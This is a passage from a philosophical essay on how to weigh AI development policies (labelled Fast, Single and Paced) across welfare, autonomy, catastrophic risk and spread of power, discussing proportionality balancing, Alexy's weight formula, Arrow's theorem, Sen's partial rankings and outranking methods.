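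The result therefore depends heavily on what "equally" means. Mougan and colleagues, who write about which safety tests a regulator may require of AI developers, suggest treating two tests as equally effective when the difference between them is negligible. A judge who considered one percentage point negligible would reject Single without any balancing. But one percentage point hardly seems negligible when a catastrophe could kill billions of people, and a judge who called it negligible would be balancing without admitting it.

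An example from Mougan and colleagues shows how the decision can fall to the last step. A regulator wants to know whether a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software, and has three ways to test it. HonestCyberEval imposes a low burden, but it shows the model which lines of code to look at, so a failure is informative while a success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is more realistic but takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to impose the highest burden. No method matches another's effectiveness at a lower burden, so the first two steps rule out none of them. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with HonestCyberEval and moving to the others if there are signs of higher risk. They write that the final choice needs a "scientifically grounded normative judgment".

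Even the balancing step doesn't rank the options. Under EU law, a measure fails this step only if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit, and regulators have some discretion on technical questions. A court could find both Single and Paced proportionate and leave the choice to the legislature.

### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to make balancing more exact. His weight formula compares a right that a measure restricts (number 1) with the aim that the measure serves (number 2):

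*W*₁,₂ = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) ÷ (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂)

*I*₁ is how seriously the measure would interfere with the right, and *I*₂ is how seriously forgoing the measure would harm the aim. *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the importance of the right and the aim in the abstract. *R*₁ and *R*₂ are how reliable the evidence is on each side. Light, moderate and serious interferences count as 1, 2 and 4. Evidence counts as 1 if it is certain, ½ if it is plausible and ¼ if it is merely not evidently false. The right takes precedence if the result is above 1, and the aim does if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, and the legislature may decide as it likes.

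One of Alexy's examples is a German case about the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic army reservist a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court made the magazine pay damages. The Federal Constitutional Court treated the damages as a serious interference with free expression. In a satirical context, the first insult did at most moderate harm to the man's honour. With equal abstract weights and certain evidence, the formula gives 4 ÷ 2 = 2, so free expression outweighs honour. The second insult did serious harm, which gives 4 ÷ 4 = 1, so the damages for it could stand.

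The same arithmetic applies to the law that would create Single. Here the right is people's self-government and the aim is to protect life. Each row of the table below changes one judgement from the previous row.

| Judgement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The loss of self-government is serious and certain. The danger to life is serious, but it is only plausible that the law would reduce it. | (4 × 1 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1 × ½) = 2 | The law fails |
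| Life also counts for twice as much in the abstract. | (4 × 1 × 1) ÷ (4 × 2 × ½) = 1 | Stalemate |
| The loss of self-government is only moderate. | (2 × 1 × 1) ÷ (4 × 2 × ½) = ½ | The law stands |

The formula is useful because it shows which judgement two people disagree about, but it doesn't settle which of them is right, and the choice of numbers can change the result. Alexy doubles the numbers at each step because he thinks a right resists interference more strongly the deeper the interference goes. Suppose a moderate and certain interference meets a serious danger backed by plausible evidence, with equal abstract weights. His scale gives 2 ÷ (4 × ½) = 1, a stalemate. If "serious" counted as 3 instead of 4, the result would be 1.33 and the right would win. No court could discover whether serious harm is twice as bad as moderate harm or only one and a half times as bad.

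### Whether courts can balance without a common measure

The best-known objection comes from US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia. In a 1988 case about a state law that burdened trade with other states, he compared balancing to "judging whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". By his reasoning, if free expression and honour share no unit, a court that claims to weigh them is just choosing between them. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas similarly objected that balancing lacks rational standards and lets judges weigh rights arbitrarily or out of habit.

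Alexy replies that judges compare how serious the interference with one right is with how important it is to protect the other, rather than comparing the two rights directly. They do this from the single point of view of the constitution, which serves as what Chang calls a covering consideration. People can also agree on rough ratings without a unit of measurement. Almost everyone would agree that a health warning on a cigarette packet is a light interference with a tobacco company's freedom and that the health risks of smoking are serious.

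I think the reply succeeds against Scalia's image, at least in easy cases, because a mile-long line is clearly long for a line and a pebble is light for a rock.

Alexy's three-grade scale is less help in close cases. Its coarse ratings produce many stalemates, and someone who finds Fast and Paced on a par might welcome that, because a stalemate leaves both choices open. But a court that wants a winner can usually get one by upgrading an interference from "moderate" to "serious", since the constitution doesn't define the boundary between them. The scale is also harder to apply to AI development as a whole, because no constitution binds everyone the verdict would affect. Alexy relies on the constitution for a common point of view from which to compare interferences, and "going well" is a much vaguer substitute.

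### Mantelero's matrices

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, accepts rough ratings for each right but refuses to combine the rights. His method starts with a description of the system and the people it affects. For each right, assessors then use three matrices, with ratings that run from low to very high:

1. The probability of harm and the number of people exposed to it give a likelihood.
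2. The gravity of the harm and the effort needed to overcome it give a severity.
3. Likelihood and severity give the overall impact on that right.

One of Mantelero's case studies is an internet-connected talking doll, which could affect children's privacy, freedom of thought and safety. The doll gets a rating for each, and a chart can show the ratings side by side. Assessors then look for ways to reduce the worst impacts. They change the design and rate each right again.

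Mantelero opposes merging these ratings into one index. Each right has its own legal protection, so good security for a child's recordings can't make up for a doll that manipulates what the child believes. When two rights conflict, he leaves the conflict to a separate balancing test. In the Canadian questionnaire, by contrast, points for privacy and dignity go into the same total.

His method still allows offsetting within a single right, because a grave harm can get a lower rating if few people are exposed to it. The two teams of social workers had the same problem. His method also can't rank two dolls when one is safer and the other more private. This is a minor problem for a designer who wants to improve one product, but it matters a great deal to someone choosing between Fast and Paced.

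### Effects that no single assessment can show

These assessments usually cover one system in one use, so a collection of them would miss effects that depend on how the systems combine. Even if nearly every system were rated "moderate" or better, that would not be enough to conclude that AI development is going well.

Suppose ten organisations, including a bank, an insurer and a housing office, each use AI to screen applicants, and each system wrongly refuses 1% of people. If the mistakes are independent, about one in ten people who apply to all of them will be wrongly refused at least once, and practically nobody will be wrongly refused by all ten. If all ten systems run on the same model and make the same mistakes, one person in a hundred will be wrongly refused by all ten, though each organisation would still report a 1% error rate.

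Power concentration is even easier to miss. If twenty government agencies split their work equally among five AI suppliers, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index for the suppliers is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If every agency then switches to the same supplier because its system is slightly better, the index rises to 10,000. Each agency's own assessment might improve, even though one company now supplies the AI used in every decision.

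HUDERIA partly allows for this. Its "big picture" questions include whether a system, alongside others with similar purposes, could contribute to wider harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Mantelero also thinks that large projects with many parts, such as smart cities, need to be assessed as a whole. But a housing office seldom knows what model the bank uses and can do little about that model. The office can also truthfully answer that its contribution is small, much as each of seven AI companies can say that stopping alone would not make the world safe.

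Adding the assessments together wouldn't solve this, and it could exaggerate some risks. If twenty systems draw on the same sensitive database, each may get points for the danger of a leak, so the total would count the same danger twenty times.

The choice between Fast, Single and Paced also comes too early for these procedures. The duty in Article 27 begins when an organisation is about to use a system, and the Canadian questionnaire covers decisions about members of the public. Neither would apply to a race between laboratories to train the next model, which is where much of Fast's 7% risk comes from. The EU's code of practice does cover some dangers from the models themselves.

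A researcher could still use the completed forms to track how many Canadian federal systems depend on the same company. Departments already record who developed and configured each system, and they must publish their final results. The count would cover only one government's systems, and somebody would have to decide how much dependence on one company is too much.

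## What social choice theorems rule out

Weights, limits and balancing tests all require somebody to decide how much one outcome matters compared with another. An evaluator could avoid that decision by treating the ranking of options on each dimension as a vote, so that one option beats another if it does better on more dimensions. She would not have to decide, for example, how many cures would justify an extra percentage point of risk.

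Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. Its theorems about elections also apply to a single evaluator who ranks options on welfare, autonomy, catastrophic risk and power concentration, because the mathematics is the same whether the rankings come from people or from dimensions.

### A cycle among Fast, Single and Paced

Suppose the evaluator sets autonomy aside because it ranks the three options in the same order as spread of power does, and she worries about counting the same loss twice. The remaining dimensions rank the options as follows.

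| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Fast | Single | Paced |
| Safety from catastrophe | Single | Paced | Fast |
| Spread of power | Paced | Fast | Single |

Fast beats Single on welfare and spread of power, Single beats Paced on welfare and safety, and Paced beats Fast on safety and spread of power. Each option loses to another on two of the three dimensions, so ranking them by a majority of dimensions produces a circle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785.

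When pairwise preferences among three options form a cycle, an evaluator who compares two options and then matches the winner against the third will always choose the third. Whoever sets the order of comparison therefore chooses the outcome.

Bringing autonomy back only partly repairs the ranking. Paced now beats Fast by three dimensions to one, and Fast beats Single by three to one, yet Paced only ties with Single. Paced is the one option that never loses, but this depends on the evaluator counting autonomy separately from spread of power. If she left autonomy out, split welfare into health and income, and ranked the options the same way on both, Fast would be the only option that never loses. If she instead split safety into two kinds of catastrophe, it would be Single.

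Cycles also occur in real data about AI. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark that tests language models on 57 subjects and records their accuracy, speed and answer length. In formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster. But GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. The team searched sets of three such measures and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

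### Arrow's theorem with dimensions as voters

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, restate his conditions for dimensions:

- **Ordering.** The rule ranks all the options, with no gaps and no circles.
- **Unrestricted domain.** It gives a ranking whatever the scores on the dimensions turn out to be.
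- **Weak Pareto.** An option that is better on every dimension is better overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The verdict on two options depends only on how those two stand on each dimension.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single dimension settles the verdict whenever two options differ on it.

Arrow also assumed that each voter only ranks the options, without indicating how strong a preference is or how it compares with anyone else's. No rule meets all of these conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of dimensions, with a minimum of two.

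The cycle in the table helps to explain why. Call a group of dimensions decisive if the verdict follows them whenever they agree. Suppose that welfare and safety are decisive together. (If they aren't, a similar argument makes spread of power decisive alone.) Both put Single above Paced, so the verdict must do so too. The rule still has to compare Fast with Paced, and it has two choices:

1. It puts Fast above Paced. It has then followed welfare against both safety and spread of power.
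2. It doesn't. Paced is then at least as good as Fast, and since Single is better than Paced, Single must also be better than Fast. Only safety puts Single above Fast, so the rule has followed safety against the other two.

Either way, one dimension has overruled the others on one pair of options, and by independence it must do so on that pair whenever the dimensions divide in this way. The same dimension must then decide other pairs too. Suppose that dimension is welfare, and add a fourth option that is worse than Paced on every dimension but may beat Fast on safety and spread of power. The verdict puts Fast above Paced because welfare does, and puts Paced above the fourth option by weak Pareto, so it must also put Fast above the fourth option. Repeating such steps makes welfare a dictator over every pair.

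### Whether the conditions suit dimensions

Arrow's conditions were meant for combining people's preferences, and some are less compelling for combining dimensions such as welfare and autonomy. But D'Ambrosio and Hedden call weak Pareto, the condition that an option better on every dimension is better overall, almost incontestable. Someone might object that spreading power is good only up to a point, because spreading it too widely would let too many people build a weapon. Hedden and Nebel would redefine the dimension as closeness to the ideal spread of power, so that more of it is always better.

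Non-dictatorship has a different moral basis when it applies to dimensions instead of people. A human dictator wrongs the people he ignores, whereas a dimension such as welfare can't be wronged. The only objection to letting one dimension dictate the ranking is that it gives bad verdicts, such as accepting any loss of welfare for a tiny gain in safety. Someone who accepts those verdicts can reject the non-dictatorship condition and so avoid the theorem's impossibility result.

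Independence rules out the points method mentioned earlier, which gives an option one point for each rival it beats on each criterion. Under that method, Paced leads Fast by 5 to 4. If someone adds two inferior copies of Fast, each scoring 80 for welfare, 50 for autonomy, 20 for safety and 50 for spread of power, Fast then leads by 12 to 11. Gordienko and colleagues found that adding one weak model to a list of fifteen reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 on world history. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

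Unrestricted domain is the condition philosophers have questioned most often when the theorems are applied to dimensions instead of voters. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that an option's standing on a value can't change while the facts about the option stay the same, whereas voters can change their minds. The facts about Fast settle how it ranks on safety, so it seems pointless to demand a rule that would also work if those same facts made it the safest option. Gordienko and colleagues also think the condition is unreasonable for benchmarks, because measures such as accuracy and speed behave in systematic ways.

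Majority voting works if the rankings have enough structure. One such structure is single-peakedness, which means the options can be placed along a single line so that each dimension has one best point and options get worse the further they are from it on either side. Three options meet this condition if at least one of them is not the worst on any dimension, but Fast, Single and Paced are each the worst on one. If Paced's cures came sooner and its welfare score rose from 40 to 75, it would no longer be the worst on any dimension, and the majority would rank Paced first, Fast second and Single third. In the benchmark data, rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures.

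Hedden and Nebel doubt that fixing the facts avoids the difficulty in general. An evaluator may not know the facts, and wants a rule that will still work if the 7% risk turns out to be 2%. "Fast" is also a broad policy that could turn out in many different ways. Even when every fact is fixed, they show that an impossibility returns if there are enough different options and the rule has to treat any two pairs of options with the same scores alike. Hurley's objection therefore works best when the evaluator knows everything about the three options and won't have to judge any others.

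D'Ambrosio and Hedden prefer to give up either the demand for a complete and transitive ranking or the assumption that each dimension only ranks the options. If the sizes of gains can be compared across dimensions, a weighted sum meets all of Arrow's other conditions. If every dimension has a ratio scale and no negative scores, a rule that multiplies the scores, each raised to a power, can also work without comparing units across dimensions.

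Arrow's theorem allows weighted scores but rules out deriving a verdict from rankings alone. It also doesn't help in choosing the weights. D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that infinitely many sets of weights satisfy the theorem's conditions, and they take this as a reason to think that "better overall" is usually vague.

### Khmelnitskaya's theorem

A weighted sum needs comparable gains on every dimension, which is a lot to ask when one measure has an interval scale and another gives only an order. Anna Khmelnitskaya's theorem, mentioned earlier, deals with this situation. In the version that Hedden and Nebel give, the evaluator sorts the dimensions into at least two groups. All the dimensions in a group have the same scale type (ordinal, interval or ratio), and no comparison is possible between dimensions in different groups. The rule must then meet these conditions:

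- It gives a complete and transitive ranking for every possible set of scores.
- Only the scores of the two options matter when it compares them.
- An option that is better on every dimension is better overall.
- The ranking is continuous, so a clear verdict survives a small enough change in the scores.
- The ranking stays the same if somebody rescales the numbers in any group in a way that its scale type allows.

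Under any rule that meets these conditions, one group of dimensions determines the verdict, and the other dimensions don't break ties. If the dimensions within that group can't be compared with each other either, a single dimension determines the verdict.

Suppose welfare and autonomy are the only two dimensions, and an option raises welfare by 10 points from today's level and lowers autonomy by 10. If the units are arbitrary and unrelated, the rule must give the same verdict when the numbers are 0.01 and 1,000. So if the option is better than today, any gain in welfare, however small, makes up for any loss of autonomy, however large. Now let the gain in welfare shrink to nothing. By continuity, losing autonomy with no gain in welfare still can't be worse than today, which means that autonomy doesn't count. If the original option is worse than today, the same reasoning shows that welfare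 doesn't count. The option can't be exactly as good as today, because then every other trade of autonomy for welfare would be too, and one with a bigger gain and a smaller loss has to be better.

The theorem doesn't cover catastrophic risk, because risk is expressed as a probability and probabilities can't be freely rescaled. But the evaluator still has to combine welfare, autonomy and spread of power when comparing options with the same risk. If she accepts the theorem's conditions for those three, one group of them determines the result of every such comparison.

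Hedden and Nebel find this result incredible. A dimension that never affects the verdict is hardly a dimension of it.

### What each way out costs

Dropping completeness permits a rule that ranks options only by dominance, but that rule ranks none of Fast, Single and Paced above another. Majority voting becomes possible if transitivity is dropped, but it can rank options in a circle.

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule that handles every set of rankings, treats all options alike, treats all dimensions alike and responds when one dimension shifts in an option's favour. Equal treatment matters greatly when the voters are people. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) explains that equal treatment excludes dictators and any scheme that gives some voters more weight than others. But D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that nobody owes fairness to dimensions,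 and some may matter more than others.

Dropping continuity permits priority rules, and also some rules that give no group outright priority. Suppose autonomy and spread of power form one group, and welfare and safety another. The evaluator could first compare each option's lower score in the first group, then break ties by the sum of welfare and safety, and break any remaining ties by the higher score in the first group. The first comparison ranks Paced (70) above Fast (60) and Single (10). But if Paced's spread of power fell to 59, Fast would rank above it, and no improvement in Paced's safety or welfare could reverse that.

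Hedden and Nebel show that some bizarre results hold even without continuity, as long as a gain on one dimension with no loss on the others always counts as an improvement. On the scores given earlier, Fast and Single both do better than today's world on welfare and worse on the other three measures. If all four measures have interval scales that can't be compared with one another, Fast and Single must either both be better than today or both be worse. The same verdict must apply to an option that raises welfare by a tenth of a point and ruins the other three.

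Another way to avoid the theorems is to let something besides the scores affect the verdict. In one of Hurley's examples, the best state of affairs is usually the one with the most welfare, but equality counts for more when someone would otherwise fall below a minimum. An evaluator of AI might similarly say that the spread of power matters more when a government is already weak. Hedden and Nebel reply that such cases usually leave out a dimension, such as how many people fall below the minimum. This seems right for most of them, but a new dimension that depends on the old ones can't vary freely, which makes it harder to require that the rule cover every possible set of scores.

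One could also argue that dimensions are comparable. Hedden and Nebel think this is harder to defend than comparing one person's welfare with another's, which at least involves two amounts of the same thing. It seems nonsensical to ask whether a country's elections are freer than its courts are independent. But we can weight the two without answering that question, because a weight only represents how much a change in each contributes to things going well.

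Hedden and Nebel's own answer allows such judgements. They think the theorem depends on a mistake about measurement, because a rule that receives only numbers can't distinguish a change of units from a change in the world. If every figure for the length, width and height of some objects doubles, the objects may be twice as long, wide and tall, or somebody may have switched from inches to half-inches. A verdict should ignore the change of units but need not ignore the change in size, and the theorem's rescaling condition makes it ignore both.

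They propose giving the rule quantities with units instead of bare numbers. Under such a rule, ten extra years of healthy life per person might make up for one percentage point of catastrophic risk. Restating the ten years as 120 months leaves the verdict unchanged, while raising the gain to 120 years can change it. There is then little reason to accept the condition about rescaling, and many sensible rules become available. The same correction is also a reply to Arrow's theorem.

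Some philosophers would still defend the condition, perhaps because they think nobody could distinguish the present world from one in which every quantity had doubled. But that claim is much more controversial than the truism that units don't matter.

Hedden and Nebel's answer seems the best of these, but it shows only that an overall verdict is possible. When a dimension can only be ranked, as with survey answers about autonomy, somebody has to decide how much each step from "low" to "medium" to "high" adds to the verdict. Their answer is compatible with many such decisions and gives no guidance on which to make.

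### When people disagree as well

People disagree about both the scores and the weights. Argyris et al. (2023), in *Value driven multidimensional welfare analysis*, call the resulting task a "double aggregation", over attributes and over individuals. They warn that the results can be highly sensitive to the formula used.

Suppose ten people each rank the options on all four dimensions. List points out in *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem* that this is in effect an election with forty voters. Under Arrow's conditions, one person's ranking on one dimension determines the collective ranking.

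The political theorist David Miller hoped to avoid such problems by separating the issues. People whose overall preferences don't fit a single left-to-right order might still line up that way on economic growth alone, or on ecology alone. If they do, a majority vote within each dimension gives a consistent ranking, so nobody has to be a dictator. But List proves that any rule that meets the Pareto and independence conditions still makes one dimension dominant, and the others can at most break its ties.

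List thinks a dominant dimension can be acceptable, since people may agree on an order of priority. They often don't, and he cites research suggesting that political parties compete more over which issues matter than over what to do about each. The dispute between Altman and Amodei is partly about which issues matter.

According to *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* (2004), acceptable rules for combining welfare across people and dimensions exist only when there is enough information to compare both people and dimensions. Too little comparability between people leads to one dictator, and too little between dimensions leads to one dominant dimension.

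The order of the two steps can also change the verdict. Suppose three people compare Fast with Paced on three dimensions. Each cell shows which option that person thinks is better on that dimension.

| | Welfare | Safety | Spread of power | Better on most dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Fast | Fast | Paced | Fast |
| Second person | Fast | Paced | Fast | Fast |
| Third person | Paced | Paced | Paced | Paced |
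| **Majority of people** | Fast | Paced | Paced | |

If each person reaches an overall verdict and they then vote, Fast wins by two to one, but if they vote on each dimension and then count the dimensions each option won, Paced wins by two to one.

Averaging scores doesn't remove the problem if people use different weights. In the next case, Ana gives welfare a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, and Ben reverses these weights. They also disagree about how well each option would do.

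| | Welfare | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, according to Ana | 90 | 30 | 78 |
| Paced, according to Ana | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Fast, according to Ben | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Paced, according to Ben | 50 | 80 | 74 |

Combining the dimensions within each person first, and then averaging the two totals, gives Fast 69 and Paced 62. Averaging across people first gives Fast 75 for welfare and 45 for safety, and gives Paced 45 for welfare and 85 for safety. With the average weights of 0.5 each, Fast gets 60 and Paced gets 65.

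The results differ because Ana expects the largest welfare gain from Fast and also cares most about welfare. Averaging her totals with Ben's multiplies her high estimate by her own high weight, whereas averaging across people first multiplies everyone's estimates by a shared weight. If Ana and Ben used the same weights, the order of the steps wouldn't matter.

Which order is better depends on what the scores mean. If they are estimates of facts, such as how soon cures will arrive, it makes sense to settle them first, perhaps with experts, and then let everybody have a say on the weights. Ana's enthusiasm for cures is no evidence that they will come sooner. If the scores instead describe how well each person's own life would go, Ana's scores belong with her weights, so it makes sense to combine those first.

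### Who sets the weights

A government could ask the public to set the weights, which seems fairer than leaving the choice to an evaluator or an AI company. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) examines a similar proposal, that an AI system should act on the combined ethical views of society. He argues that society has no single combined view, because the result depends on whose views count and how they are measured and combined. The designers have to make these choices before the process can begin, just as men made the decision that first gave women in the United States the vote.

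About a quarter of the world's people were under 15 when Baum wrote, and most polls would leave them out. Polls also omit people not yet born, who could vastly outnumber the living and would suffer much of the harm from a catastrophe. Somebody could answer on their behalf, but the organisers would have to choose that person and decide how many votes to give them. Baum also considers animals and AI systems. Anyone able to copy AI systems could use them to outvote humanity.

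Measurement can matter just as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future compared with the present. The yearly discount rates ran from −6% to infinity, and he attributes much of the variation to how researchers measured them. At −6%, a cure that arrives in twenty years is worth about 3.4 times as much as the same cure today, and at an infinite rate it is worth nothing. Since Paced's cures come late, the choice of survey method could decide between Paced and Fast.

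People can also contradict themselves. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her behaviour would speed, while one that asked for her opinion would save energy. Someone who tells a pollster that autonomy matters most to her may likewise let an AI assistant make most of her decisions. Some researchers would measure what people would want after long reflection, but whoever runs the exercise then has to choose a method of reflection. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's views, since moral philosophers sometimes follow an argument to an alarming conclusion.

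Asking people how strongly they feel can break a cycle like Condorcet's, if the strength of one person's feeling can be compared with another's. This fails for people who refuse to trade a value for any amount of another. If one voter gives infinite weight to safety and another gives infinite weight to self-government, the weights cannot be averaged. Capping both weights would make an average possible, but it would misrepresent what the voters said.

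*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum, a different Baum, and Slavkovik, 2025) develops the argument further. It distinguishes combining values within a decision from combining the opinions of different people. In its example, an AI moderator must decide whether to remove a post containing the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Removing the post follows the rule against showing naked children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up breaks that rule but preserves the document, and the picture is also in the public domain. If the moderator counts the considerations in favour of each choice, the post stays up by two to one. If any consideration against a choice acts as a veto, neither choice is permissible.

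A poll on whether to remove the photograph doesn't avoid that choice of rule, because the organisers still have to decide whom to ask and how to count. Each respondent also has to weigh dignity against history to answer. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that polling only moves the weighing of values elsewhere, often to a place where nobody can inspect it. They don't reject polls, but they want pollsters to state their assumptions and let others challenge and revise those assumptions.

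The objection is weaker when a poll asks about weights directly. If citizens say how many points of welfare would make up for a percentage point of risk, the trade-off is explicit, and anyone can redo the calculation with a different sample or a median instead of an average. The organisers still make choices, but critics can see how much each one affects the result.

Baum and Slavkovik also think that some decisions shouldn't go to a vote. If someone wants her phone to block nude images, a national average of opinions about nudity is no good reason to overrule her. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can always leave people such private decisions and also respect every unanimous preference. Leaving private decisions to individuals is still an attractive principle, and it would let people decide much of how AI affects their own lives. It doesn't help with the choice between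 Fast and Paced, because a person who rejects Fast's 7% risk of catastrophe can't opt out of it when her neighbours accept it.

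## Partial rankings and choice when no option is best

People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on a range for each. These ranges are sometimes enough to eliminate an option, but they often leave several that nobody can rank against one another, so someone has to choose without a best option.

### Ranking options under every admissible weighting

Amartya Sen's intersection approach ranks one option above another only if the first ranks higher under every admissible set of weights. Sen developed it in the 1970s to compare income distributions, because measures of inequality often rank the same distributions differently.

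Suppose everyone accepts that each of the four dimensions deserves a weight of at least 0.2. That leaves 0.2 to distribute, so no weight can exceed 0.4. An evaluator can find out whether one option beats another under every allowed weighting by checking only the four extreme cases, in which a single dimension gets all of the spare 0.2.

| Dimension with a weight of 0.4 | Fast | Single | Paced |
|---|---|---|---|
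| Welfare | **66** | 54 | 58 |
| Autonomy | 60 | 48 | **64** |
| Safety from catastrophe | 54 | 56 | **64** |
| Spread of power | 60 | 42 | **64** |

Single always scores below Paced, so it drops out. Fast and Paced stay unranked because their order depends on the weights. Fast wins by 66 to 58 when welfare gets the spare weight, but Paced wins in the other three rows and by 62.5 to 60 with equal weights.

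The result depends on the lowest weight that people allow.

| Lowest weight allowed | What every admissible weighting supports |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | Nothing |
| 0.20 | Paced above Single |
| 0.21 | Paced above Single, and Fast above Single |
| 0.24 | Paced above Fast, and Fast above Single |

Requiring every weight to be at least 0.24 gives a complete ranking, but it also prevents any weight from exceeding 0.28, which is practically the same as choosing equal weights. People who disagree about the weights may therefore also disagree about what range to allow. That disagreement should be milder, because people can often agree that a weighting is too extreme without agreeing on the right one. According to *A new dominance intensity method to deal with ordinal information*, the information in most complex real decisions is imprecise, and analysts often have only bounds to work with.

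The range is clearer when stated as exchange rates. A minimum of 0.2 means that one percentage point of catastrophic risk counts for between 5 and 20 points of welfare. If the safety scale ended at a 20% risk instead of 10%, the same minimum would mean between 2.5 and 10 points.

The admissible weightings can also belong to different people. The approach then ranks one option above another only when everyone does. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, gives the example of Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft, who both wanted to abolish slavery. Smith would probably have left more to markets afterwards, but they didn't have to settle that first. Similarly, supporters of Fast and of Paced could both back checks for hidden loyalties in AI systems, which would improve either option.

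### Outranking methods

Outranking methods also leave gaps in a ranking, but they compare options two at a time instead of adding up scores. Bernard Roy, a French mathematician, created the first of them, ELECTRE, in the 1960s. In its simpler versions, one option outranks another if it passes two tests:

- **Concordance:** the dimensions on which it is at least as good carry enough of the total weight.
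- **Discordance:** it isn't too much worse on any other dimension. A shortfall above a set size acts as a veto.

Suppose the four criteria have equal weight. One option outranks another if it is at least as good on criteria carrying at least 70% of the weight, unless a shortfall of more than 60 points on any criterion vetoes it. Paced is at least as good as Fast on autonomy, safety and spread of power, which carry 75% of the weight, and its 50-point shortfall on welfare is too small for a veto, so it outranks Fast. Fast does not outrank Paced, because it is at least as good only on welfare. If the veto applied to shortfalls of more than 45 points, neither option would outrank the other.

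The concordance test ignores the size of a lead, so Paced's 10-point lead on autonomy counts as much as its 40-point lead on safety. Many versions therefore treat small differences as ties. If differences of up to 10 points don't count, Fast ties with Paced on autonomy and spread of power, and the criteria on which Fast is at least as good as Paced also carry 75% of the weight.

| | Every difference counts | Differences of up to 10 don't count |
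|---|---|---|
| Veto above 60 points | Paced outranks Fast | Each outranks the other |
| Veto above 45 points | Neither outranks the other | Fast outranks Paced |

The thresholds seem harder to justify than weights, because a weight in a weighted sum at least corresponds to a trade-off that people can debate.

Outranking also need not be transitive. When every difference counts and the veto is above 60, Paced outranks Fast and Fast outranks Single, but Paced doesn't outrank Single, because each is better than the other on two dimensions. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that incomplete preferences can be rational without being transitive, as long as they meet a weaker condition that forbids cycles containing a strict preference.

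PROMETHEE, a later method, accounts for the size of each lead. Suppose a lead of 50 points or more counts fully and smaller leads count in proportion. The case for Paced over Fast is then 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.2) = 0.30, and the case for Fast over Paced is 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. PROMETHEE averages such figures over all of an option's rivals.

A veto in ELECTRE depends on the gap between two options on a dimension, whereas a limit applies to a single option's level on it. *Veto Values in Group Decision Making within MAUT* proposes a weighted sum with vetoes that are closer to limits. Each decision maker with veto power sets a value on every dimension to express the limits of what they want.

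### Choosing something that nothing beats

Sen thinks that reason requires only the choice of a maximal option, which is one that no available option beats. Many people think that a rational chooser looks for the best option, which Sen calls optimal, meaning one that is at least as good as every other. With weights of at least 0.2, none of the three options is optimal, but Fast and Paced are both maximal.

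Sen gives the example of Ashraf, who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anybody, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After all the reasoning he can do, Ashraf may find that neither attack is worse and that they aren't equally bad. He can still rank many other outcomes, and would accept the loss of Nineveh to prevent the destruction of all Iraq. Sen thinks Ashraf may reasonably prevent either attack, but can't determine which one to prevent by reasoning alone.

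Sen separates this kind of gap, which remains after all the reasoning is done, from a tentative one that more time or information would close. He illustrates the second kind with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks. In the usual story the haystacks are equally good, but Sen thinks one was probably larger and that the ass died because it couldn't tell which, when it should have eaten from either.

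In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) makes the related point that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. This is often true of AI policy. If governments wait until they can rank Fast and Paced, companies will keep developing AI, and without coordination the result will look more like Fast.

Some philosophers think the chosen option need not even be maximal, and that people may sometimes settle for one that is good enough when a better one is available. A government that held this view could choose Single if it thought Single good enough, even though every admissible weighting favours Paced. It is hard to see how the government would justify that choice to people who wanted Paced.

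### Switching until everyone is worse off

A well-known objection is that a series of permissible choices can leave the chooser worse off. Suppose a country starts with Paced and keeps the rule that every weight must be at least 0.2. A new government switches to a version of Fast that scores 85 for welfare instead of 90. The switch is permissible because this weaker Fast and Paced are unranked. The next government returns to Paced, but companies have stopped trusting one another, so Paced now scores 5 points less on every dimension. This weaker Paced and the weaker Fast are also unranked, so the second switch is permissible too. The country now has an option that is worse on every dimension than the one it started with.

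The chooser can do even worse if she pays to end up back where she started. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe someone who has no preference between A and B, or between A and B+, which is slightly better than B. She swaps A for B, pays ten cents to trade B for B+, swaps B+ for A, and starts again, losing ten cents each time.

One of several replies in *Incommensurable Values* is that constantly switching between options defeats their purpose. A career succeeds only if the person sticks with it, and the same is surely true of safety standards or a treaty on the pace of AI development.

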